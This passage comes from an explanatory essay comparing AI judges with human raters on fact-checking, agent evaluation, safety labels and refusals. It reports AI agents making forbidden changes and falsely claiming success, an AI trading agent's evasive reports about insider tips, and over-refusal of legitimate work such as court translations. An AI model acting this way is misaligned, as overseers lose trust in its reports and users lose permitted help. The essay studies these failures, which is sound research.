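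Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually respond by preferring the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Consider a rater who usually picks the more accurate answer but picks the longer one when she is tired. The natural explanation is that she values accuracy and that tiredness biases her. At least three others predict exactly the same labels:

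- She values nothing, and her choices are pure habit.
- She values making exactly the choices she makes, and she makes them perfectly rationally.
- She hates every choice she makes, and she always picks what she likes least.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation of her behaviour can be run to reproduce it. The sensible explanation should be longer, since it also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.

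Choosing the simplest explanation of a rater's behaviour cannot distinguish her values from their opposite. The sensible explanation is that she wants accurate answers and her planner pursues what she wants. Another explanation is that she wants inaccurate answers but her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program that encodes the second explanation is barely longer.

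Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. The result holds only for "reasonable" languages, and how to define "reasonable" is an open problem. Still, a language that made the sensible explanation short would need the answer built into it, which is close to what they set out to show.

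The dispute over AI feedback has the same structure. Suppose raters choose confident answers more often than an AI judge does. The judge is drifting from the raters' values if they value confidence, but correcting their mistakes if they value accuracy and the confident tone fools them. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels won't decide between them. Asking raters for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, gives researchers more evidence, but what people say is also behaviour, so it helps only if researchers assume that people describe their own values more or less accurately.

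The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any circumstances, he argued, working out what the person wants would still be an unsolved problem. A system can match people by copying what they do, mistakes included, but to do better it needs an account of which actions were mistakes. If that account is wrong, the system will pursue the wrong goals. An AI judge that is meant to improve on its raters therefore needs an account of their mistakes.

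### Assumptions that get round the problem

Researchers may still be able to learn what people value, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about a person's values or mistakes that observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone else is being irrational. However, any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the data may not show it.

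The most common assumption about rater error is that people choose somewhat at random but make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The formula for the standard reward model in RLHF includes this assumption. It works well for slips of attention, but it means that any consistent bias, such as a tired rater's habit of picking longer answers, counts as a preference.

Researchers can instead build particular biases into the planner. Some have done this for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, inferring the bias and the person's preferences together. For preference labels, a developer might decide that length should never count in an answer's favour and subtract its effect. That would correct the tired rater's labels, but it would also override the choice of a student who preferred the longer explanation because she needed the extra steps. Any bias the developer didn't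 list would still be mistaken for a value.

Another option is to treat people's considered judgements as the standard, for instance by giving raters more time or by asking other people which of the raters' choices look like mistakes. But somebody must decide how much reflection is enough and whose opinion of a mistake counts. If the people consulted share a prejudice, it becomes part of the standard.

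Developers could also learn what mistakes raters make on questions with known answers and assume that they make the same mistakes on other questions. This uses the firmest evidence, but it depends on the two kinds of question being alike. A rater who is misled by a confident tone in answers about chemistry may also be misled by it in advice to a grieving friend, or she may think, on reflection, that a grieving friend needs someone who sounds sure.

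## Where model judges have beaten crowdworkers on facts

The best-known comparison of an AI judge with human raters on questions of fact is Google DeepMind's 2024 test of SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual claims, search Google for evidence on each one, and decide whether the results support it. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims and cost about a twentieth as much. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76.

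### How large was SAFE's lead?

SAFE and the raters disagreed on 28% of the claims. The raters can have been right in at most 24 of the 100 sampled disagreements, so SAFE's overall lead in accuracy was at least

$$(0.76-0.24)\times 28 \approx 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

SAFE's lead over the raters would be larger if both were wrong in some of the disagreements, which is possible because SAFE can set a claim aside as irrelevant. If the raters were right in 19 of the 100, for example, the lead would be about 16 points. The small sample adds more uncertainty than this does. SAFE was right in 76 of the 100 sampled disagreements, so its rate across all disagreements could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 84%, which would put the lead between roughly 10 and 19 points.

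The sample doesn't cover the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the raters agreed. If both were right about all of those claims, SAFE's accuracy was about 93% and the raters' about 79%. If both were wrong about a tenth of them, the figures fall to 86% and 72%. SAFE's lead is the same in both cases, but a developer who plans to train a model on SAFE's labels also needs to know how many are wrong.

### Better than which humans?

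The SAFE paper claimed that language models can achieve "superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of hype, objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowdworker, not a real fact-checker. He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that justifying the word would require testing SAFE against expert fact-checkers.

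Marcus's objection matters when a developer wants to replace experts or could afford to hire them, but it doesn't affect whether SAFE's labels are better than the crowdworkers' labels they would replace.

Two earlier comparisons had the same limitation. Both used the judgements of experts or trained annotators as the standard, so neither could show a machine outperforming those people. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations. The translators ranked the translation systems very differently from crowdworkers, and some automatic metrics came closer to the translators' judgements than the crowdworkers did. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowdworkers, measured against trained annotators' labels. Since then, Calderon and colleagues have found models that could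 replace human raters on most of the annotation tasks they tried, but not on experts' comparisons of chatbot conversations.

Experts can also do badly when claims are hard to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper in their field, to check AI-written research reports on questions from that field. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%.

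The specialists did much better as reviewers. When an AI verifier's verdict differed from an existing label, a specialist decided whether the verifier's evidence was stronger than the case for the old label. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from looking at the same claims again.

SAFE did poorly on specialist research claims. On the project's benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points less accurate than the researchers' own verifier. That gap may be inflated, because the researchers' verifiers also helped revise the benchmark's labels. Still, the experiment suggests that neither SAFE nor an expert working alone is a reliable source of reference labels for such claims.

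### True claims that a search fails to confirm

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on 786 claims from AI-written biographies. Three trained university students, who could search the whole internet, labelled every claim. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84.5% of the claims.

SAFE made some errors because it relied on snippets, the short extracts under each link in Google's results. For example, one claim was that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support this, but the snippets mostly gave his date of birth and film credits, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported.

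Another claim was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, which is true. SAFE searches five times for each claim, but here the searches kept returning a snippet that listed "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before the words "Academy Awards", and SAFE concluded that the film had 50 Academy Award nominations. Zhao and colleagues' own method starts with a Wikipedia page and runs a single search only if the page doesn't support the claim. It agreed with the students on 89.3% of claims, at about a seventh of SAFE's cost.

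SAFE also treats every statement as checkable. *VeriScore* (2024), which introduced a rival method, gives the example of an answer that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No search will confirm that comparison, so it could unfairly lower the answer's score.

VeriScore's negative verdicts are less reliable than its positive ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked a sample of 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

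A tool that marks a claim as unsupported whenever it finds too little evidence will reject more true claims about obscure subjects than about famous ones. A model trained on these labels would learn to avoid little-known facts as well as false ones. If asked about the history of a small village, for example, it might leave out accurate details recorded only in a local archive.

### Google DeepMind's test with 1,918 sentences

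The SAFE comparison did not show how often SAFE and the crowdworkers were both wrong. A later Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem because it had a reference label for every item. It used 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference.

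The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by another group of trained raters. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the judge's confidence.

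The researchers also recruited 475 crowdworkers and collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A single crowdworker matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and the AI judge 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, but the judge leads on either figure.)

Part of the judge's lead may come from how the researchers scored the answers. They counted a crowdworker's "can't confidently assess" as wrong, whereas the judge always gave a verdict. The judge had also learned from people trained to check facts, so it may have applied the reference raters' standard for accuracy in borderline cases. A crowdworker with a short tutorial had less chance to learn that standard.

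### Why the majority vote helped so little

If their errors were independent, a majority of five such raters would be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers were right only 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

One possible reason is that some sentences were much harder than others. Suppose that 98% of raters get the easy half of the sentences right, but only 52% get the hard half right. The average rater is then right 75% of the time, and a majority of five is right only 77% of the time. Raters make hardly any mistakes on the easy half for a vote to correct. They are close to guessing on the hard half, so a vote among five of them is only slightly more accurate than one rater's answer.

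The raters may also have shared errors, for example because most of them relied on the same outdated search result. The two accuracy figures can't show how much each explanation contributed. In either case, paying for more crowdworkers per sentence would improve accuracy less than the formula for independent errors predicts.

### Dividing the work between people and the judge

The judge was much less accurate when its 50 runs gave mixed answers. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it matched the reference label 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. On the other 1,638 sentences, the overall results imply that the judge was right about 92% of the time and the majority vote about 82%.

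Jain and colleagues therefore used the crowdworkers' labels for the 280 uncertain sentences and the judge's labels for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, only 1.6 percentage points more than the judge alone, because the crowdworkers' labels replaced the judge's on just 15% of the sentences. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

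### Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict

The researchers next tried to help the crowdworkers with those 280 sentences by showing groups of about 70 people different parts of the judge's output. The judge was less accurate than the crowdworkers on this set, so its help could easily have made them worse. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, separately for the sentences the judge got right and those it got wrong.

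| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | Judge was right | Judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row. It shows how much the raters over-relied on the judge, making mistakes they would have avoided on their own. Seeing the judge's verdict and reasoning helped them a lot when the judge was right, but the harm when it was wrong cancelled out most of the benefit, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. The raters had read several warnings that the judge could be mistaken.

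Search results and quotations helped raters when the judge was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been sound even when the judge drew the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the judge is checking the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" and finds a web page saying that builders finished the bridge in 1932. A rater who sees the verdict "accurate" can accept it without reading the quotation closely, but one who sees only the quotation has to work out what it proves and may notice that it doesn't give an opening date.

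The choice of quotations seems to matter. Raters who saw the search results without the quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as those with no help. Another group saw two outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it wasn't. They scored 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much text that many ignored it.

A larger follow-up collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who had seen the evidence. That vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised the combination's accuracy to 91.3%.

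### Practice mattered more than pay

The follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A third round of experiments makes this more likely. By then, crowdworkers without any help were right on 82.7% of the full set individually and 85.8% by majority vote, within two points of the judge. Combining their majority vote with the judge's labels gave 90.3% accuracy when the crowdworkers had no help and 90.5% when they saw the evidence. Seeing the judge's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

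Offering crowdworkers a bonus for accuracy helped less than practice did. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance. If carelessness had caused most of the errors, the bonus should have helped more, although some workers may have thought they couldn't reach 80% on such hard sentences.

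This complicates the argument that AI feedback corrects careless raters. The AI judge corrected many of the crowdworkers' labels, but the crowdworkers seem to have lacked skill more than effort, and they gained some of that skill with practice. Marcus's objection therefore applies even without professional fact-checkers. A judge's lead over people who are new to a task can shrink within a few weeks as they improve.

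### Judging what an agent did

Fact-checking tools compare a statement with evidence they can search for. AI judges have done much worse at deciding whether AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text, have done their job properly.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated airline or shop. The agent can change the company's database, for example by cancelling a booking, but should refuse when a customer asks for a change that the written policy forbids. The benchmark normally scores each episode by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with the correct outcome. Im ran 2,160 episodes and also had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, read each transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

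When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's recorded outcome on only 56.2% of episodes, and passing every episode would have produced 53% agreement. The judge passed about 96% of all episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Its kappa with the recorded outcome is about 0.07, barely above chance.

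To check whether the benchmark or the judge was wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the benchmark 82% of the time and the judge 58%, after weighting to represent all 2,160 episodes. They also found 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it. The judge passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when Im gave it the complete transcripts instead of shortened ones.

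The judge had not seen the policy, so it could not be sure that these changes were forbidden. When Im added the policy to its prompt, it still passed all 11. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But the policy made this judge much stricter without making its verdicts more accurate overall. With the policy, it failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the two annotators considered entirely correct, up from 11 without it.

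A simple rule that used no language model caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct episodes. It failed any episode in which the database changed when it shouldn't have, or stayed the same when it should have changed. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark told it whether each task called for a change. Im also counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, so the rule could not have missed one. The rule also couldn't detect an expected change that had the wrong content. Still, a company that can specify which requests should lead to a change can check that part of an agent's work without an AI judge.

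*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the judges' leniency. It tested whether five judge models could tell real successes on the same benchmark from episodes in which the agent wrongly claimed to have succeeded. The measure was the probability that a judge would give a false success a higher failure score than a real one, with both chosen at random. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with a full description of the correct outcome. Three of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave much lower failure scores when the agent said it had succeeded than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

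Training an agent on such verdicts would reward it for announcing success. Jain and colleagues' method sends uncertain cases to people, but it wouldn't prevent this if it measured confidence by asking the judge the same question repeatedly, because Im's judge nearly always repeated its mistakes. To find those mistakes, a developer would have to check a sample of the episodes the judge passed, including those it passed every time.

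### Where to draw the line

A judge and a human rater with the same evidence can still disagree about how closely a claim has to match it. Suppose a video says that magnesium may help some people sleep, and a chatbot cites it for the claim that magnesium improves sleep. One reader might accept this as a fair summary, while another might think it overstates the evidence.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, found many disputes of this kind. They collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video and had three AI judges compare each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 marked 12.2–18.7% of the claims as unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast marked 3.7–6.5%.

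Most of this gap came from overstatement, which accounted for 60–66% of the claims GPT-5.2 rejected. The other two judges mainly objected to details they couldn't find in the video's text, such as an exact date. In a sample of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for overstatement. GPT-5.2 agreed with 94% of a second annotator's labels on a different sample.

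Some of the rejected claims may have been accurate, because the judges couldn't see the videos. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for 997 claims, about half of which it had previously rejected, it accepted about 125 more than before. These verdicts changed because the judge had more evidence. Disputes about overstatement are different because they remain after everyone has seen the same video.

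Human fact-checkers also differ in how strict they are. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims on which their three annotators had disagreed, and found that mistakes explained only 24% of the disagreements. Most of the rest came from differences in interpretation or strictness, or from ambiguous wording. One claim was that the pharaoh Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". Some annotators accepted it because he had defended the country against outside threats, while others thought defending a country was not the same as making it stable.

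A judge that rejects more claims than a human rater may therefore be finding errors that the rater missed, or applying a stricter standard to the same facts. Before comparing the judge with human raters, a developer has to decide how much overstatement to allow. In medical advice, the difference between "may help" and "improves" could affect what a patient does, so GPT-5.2's stricter labels might be an improvement. The same strictness could train a chatbot that recommends films to qualify remarks that nobody would take literally.

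## Who is right on safety, morality, culture and quality

People and AI judges also differ in strictness on questions of safety and morality, where a reference label may record somebody's opinion instead of a fact. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Three raters judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Other raters judged the same items with a model's help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also each judged every item alone.

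The unassisted humans were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so when exactly one of them was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time.

This near tie doesn't show that people are about as good as models at safety work in general, because the team chose datasets that models found hard and rejected some on which a model already scored about 96%. It also accepted datasets with up to 10% of labels wrong, which is large compared with the gap of 2.8 percentage points.

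Human errors resembled Sonnet's less than Gemini's errors did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models' errors. Gemini was more accurate than the humans overall, but the humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

### What each answer key records

An answer key can record a fact, a written rule, or one person's taste. The table gives results for the 3,163 items the team kept for testing.

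| Dataset | What the rater decided | What the "right" answer records | Humans | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS | The answer to a question that needs a web search | A fact | 80% | 81% |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | A fact about a culture | 71% | 73% |
| BBEH-Safety | Puzzles about logic, causes, sarcasm, humour and pronouns | The puzzle's set answer | 40% | 49% |
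| Difference awareness | When groups should be treated differently | What a law or medical source says | 38% | 84% |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should do a task | The benchmark's view of what is too dangerous | 85% | 78% |
| Liars' Bench | Whether an AI's last message was deceptive | A definition of deception, applied to the message | 47% | 47% |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | Possibly whether a hidden task succeeded | 61% | 69% |
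| Attune | Which of two replies was better | One user's preference | 46% | 53% |

Sonnet's largest lead was on the difference-awareness set, which Shi and colleagues classify under bias and fairness. They built it from legislation and medical sources, so it mostly tests knowledge of what those sources say. Suppose a question asks whether a clinic should offer a screening test only to women. A rater who says no because everyone deserves equal treatment is wrong about the medical guideline, but may be giving her honest view of what is fair. Sonnet's lead is therefore good evidence that it knows more law and medicine than the raters, but weak evidence of better moral judgement. The test portion also contained only 58 of these items.

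The idea of a right answer is even weaker on Attune. Raters chose the reply they preferred, and the team marked them wrong if the original user had preferred the other one. Guessing would score 50%, and neither the humans nor Sonnet did clearly better. When the two disagreed, the humans agreed with the original user on 42 of the 67 pairs of nearly identical replies, and Sonnet did on 75 of the 103 other pairs. But the original users had seen an earlier conversation that the raters and Sonnet had not. In one case, a user preferred a reply that ended with a question about a film the user had watched. Sonnet objected that the film came out of nowhere, which was reasonable without the earlier messages.

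CulturalBench's questions are factual, but their format may have affected who won. Raters could mark several statements as true, though 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement. The humans won 96 disagreements and Sonnet won 23 when Sonnet marked several statements, but Sonnet won 133 and the humans won 20 when it marked only one. Some of the humans' success may come from expecting a single right answer rather than from knowing more about the culture.

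### Stricter about danger, more lenient about deception

SafeAgentBench is the clearest case in which people outperformed Sonnet on safety. On tasks that spelled out what the robot should do and with which objects, the humans refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the humans accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, accepting 15 that the humans refused, while the humans accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

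These figures mostly show that the humans were stricter. They disagreed with Sonnet on 66 of these tasks, and the humans were the ones who refused in 63 of them. Their strictness was usually right because most of the disputed tasks were dangerous. In a real home, where nearly every request is harmless, the same strictness would produce far more needless refusals for each accident it prevented, and the family would have to decide how many it would accept to avoid a fire.

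The strict human standard also came from only 11 raters, who supplied all the unassisted ratings for the 640 tasks. Some of the benchmark's labels are judgement calls. One requires a robot to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance", and Shi and colleagues call that label debatable.

Sonnet was stricter than the humans about deception. One part of Liars' Bench contains reports that an AI trading agent wrote to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive when the humans had cleared them, and the reverse happened only twice. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the humans missed. In one disputed report, the agent wrote that it had not acted "directly" on the tip but had "considered the possibility". The answer key counts this as honest because the report mentions the tip. A compliance officer might call it evasive, as Sonnet did,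 so at least some of Sonnet's 31 errors may reflect a different view of how much an honest report has to disclose.

### When raters see a model's answers

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of helping raters. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

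Neither method changed overall human accuracy much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items the assisting model got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. On the items the model got right, it rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

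This comparison is observational, because the team collected the assisted and unassisted ratings in separate studies and its records don't establish that it assigned people to them at random. Still, if one group had been more skilled, it should have been more accurate both where the model was right and where it was wrong. Instead, accuracy with assistance was higher where the model was right and lower where it was wrong, as it would be if raters deferred to the model.

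Individual cases also look like raters deferring to Sonnet. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that a statement about eating disorders matched the user's "demographic trend", which made sense only if the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. Sonnet's suggestions included that answer but Sonnet rated the other answer much more likely, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions chose the other answer. They had not seen Sonnet's ranking, so its arguments alone may have persuaded them. Across Liars' Bench, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time.

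AI suggestions can make raters' labels less independent of the AI than they appear. Raters could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items before they saw its suggestions, but on only about 7% afterwards. A developer who used the assisted labels to measure Sonnet's bias, as in Xia and colleagues' correction method, would underestimate it. Showing raters evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, may avoid some of this influence.

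Choosing between the human and AI labels afterwards, if they are kept separate, is also difficult. Picking the correct label every time would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, even the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two sources. On unsafe household tasks, a rule that trusted repeated answers, as Jain and colleagues' method did, missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

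### Refusals as drift

The people in Shi and colleagues' study were stricter than Sonnet about household robots, but chatbot users tend to like refusals less than AI judges do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and vote between two chatbots' answers. The judges rated ethical refusals, which cite harm or principle, more favourably than the users did. Pasch found no such gap for technical refusals, such as a chatbot saying it has no access to live data.

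This looks like drift if the target is what users want. The users wrote the prompts and knew why they were asking. A model trained on the judges' labels would learn to refuse more often than a model trained on the users' votes.

Refusals can also do damage when the request is plainly legitimate, such as when a court needs to translate a threat or summarise a description of violence. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. Three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.98. So AI judges can recognise refusals reliably, but deciding whether a refusal was a good answer is a different task.

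*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tests models on 610 conversations about mental health, of which Claude Opus 5 refused 10. Most of these 10 concerned psychiatric medication or came from users who wrote as clinicians asking about a patient's care. AI judges scored the refusals near or below zero. This suggests that judges don't favour every refusal, although these responses were empty and so contained no moral explanation for a judge to reward. A judge that checks whether an answer contains the medical information a patient needs is unlikely to reward a reply that omits it.

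Whether a model refuses can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with ethics. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put two veterinary questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in many versions. Under two settings, the model refused 471 to 479 times. Under a third, which gave it a budget for reasoning before it answered, it never refused in 480 attempts. If a judge's judgments of what is acceptable changed as easily, a developer could change the values in the training labels by changing a technical setting.

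Sometimes the judge refuses to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge refused to assess a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another refused none. The refusals are concentrated on medical and other sensitive topics, where they matter most, so a developer who drops the missing verdicts will have fewer labels on those topics.

### Refusals as correction

The opposite argument is that the user's vote is the wrong target. Suppose a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. One chatbot explains how, and the other declines. He votes for the explanation, while an AI judge prefers the refusal. His vote accurately records what he wants but doesn't account for his girlfriend's interests. If the label should reflect the interests of everyone the answer affects, the judge has corrected the label.

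Votes from Chatbot Arena also come from people who chose what to ask. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the site, now called LMArena, to model both whether users make risky requests and which answers they prefer. People who often make risky requests will cast more of the votes on refusals, so those votes may not represent users in general, let alone the people the answers could harm.

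The most important fact for deciding between the two arguments is how many of the disputed requests would have led to harm if the chatbot had answered. If expert reviewers found that 80 out of 100 refusals favoured by the judge had prevented serious harm to someone else, the judge would mostly be correcting the users, but if they found that only five had, it would mostly be rewarding unhelpfulness. Pasch's comparison of ratings does not measure how many refusals prevented harm.

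It is also unclear whether the judge responds to the danger of the request or the moral language of the refusal. The gap appeared only for ethical refusals, which suggests that the language matters. But chatbots give ethical and technical refusals to different requests, so the danger could explain the gap too. A researcher could separate the two by writing pairs of refusals to the same request that withhold the same information, with only one appealing to ethics. If a judge still preferred the ethical version, it would be rewarding the wording, and a model could learn to moralise without becoming safer.

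Users may object less to the refusal than to how the chatbot delivers it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it covered justified refusals on ethical grounds, which put the blame on the user. Earlier research reviewed in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that users generally prefer refusals that give a reason and offer an alternative. The man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages might accept advice on how to talk to her about his suspicions. If users rated refusals of that kind much higher, much of their disagreement with AI judges would be about how chatbots refuse rather than whether they should.

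None of these facts would settle cases where only the user is at risk. An adult who asks about the dangers of a long fast may want a frank answer, while an AI judge may give a higher rating to one that sends him to a doctor. Both sides can agree on the medical risk and still disagree about how far a chatbot should protect people from their own choices.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Refusing a request is a form of inaction, and language models seem to favour inaction in moral dilemmas too. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and several language models. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from failing to act. The models showed this omission bias more strongly. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers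 reworded the question.

The effect of wording is the easier of these findings to call an error, because we don't need to know which moral view is right. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my sister that her husband is having an affair?" and it says no. She then asks, "Should I keep the affair from my sister?" and it says no again. The answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. A judge that did this would produce labels that depend on how a developer phrased the question.

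The stronger preference for inaction is harder to assess. If the target is how people judge these dilemmas, it is a move away from people's values. But people's judgements may be mistaken. Someone who cares only about consequences would say that people are already too reluctant to act and that the models are worse, while someone who thinks that causing harm is much worse than allowing it might prefer the models' answers. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. This fits the argument that training can move a model's moral judgements away from people's, though the study did not test AI feedback in particular.

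These biases could also help explain why AI judges like ethical refusals, but neither Pasch nor Cheung and colleagues tested this. Refusals don't appear to explain the yes–no bias itself. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the largest biases occurred where models refused less than 1% of the time, and models that often refused showed only small biases. So a judge that answers every moral question may still have this bias.

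### Where truth and politics overlap

Training a model to be accurate may also change which political side it favours. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models on datasets meant to teach truthfulness, then had them score left-leaning and right-leaning statements. They tended to score the left-leaning statements higher. Existing reward models trained on human preferences showed the same bias, and the bias was stronger in larger models.

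Some of this lean could be an improvement. If a politician on the right denies that the climate is warming, a truthful reward model should give the denial a low score, and it would then look left-leaning because it was right about the facts. That defence doesn't work for "The government should raise the minimum wage". Facts about jobs and prices bear on that statement, but people can accept all of them and still disagree, because they give different weight to low-paid workers, small businesses and the role of the state. If training on facts raises the score of such a statement, the reward model has learned a preference that the facts alone don't justify.

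A developer could distinguish accuracy from a change in values by scoring factual claims and policy recommendations separately. A lean that appeared only in the factual claims could be accuracy, and fact-checkers could test it claim by claim. A lean in the recommendations would be a change in values. Comparing the reward model with human raters wouldn't be enough to find that change, because the models trained on human preferences had a similar lean.

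### Clinical advice in Rwanda

Ratings of medical advice mix facts with judgement, and the people who make them usually have relevant training. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians and five AI judges to rate about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Language models wrote some of the answers and other clinicians wrote the rest. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether it left out important information or showed an understanding of the local context.

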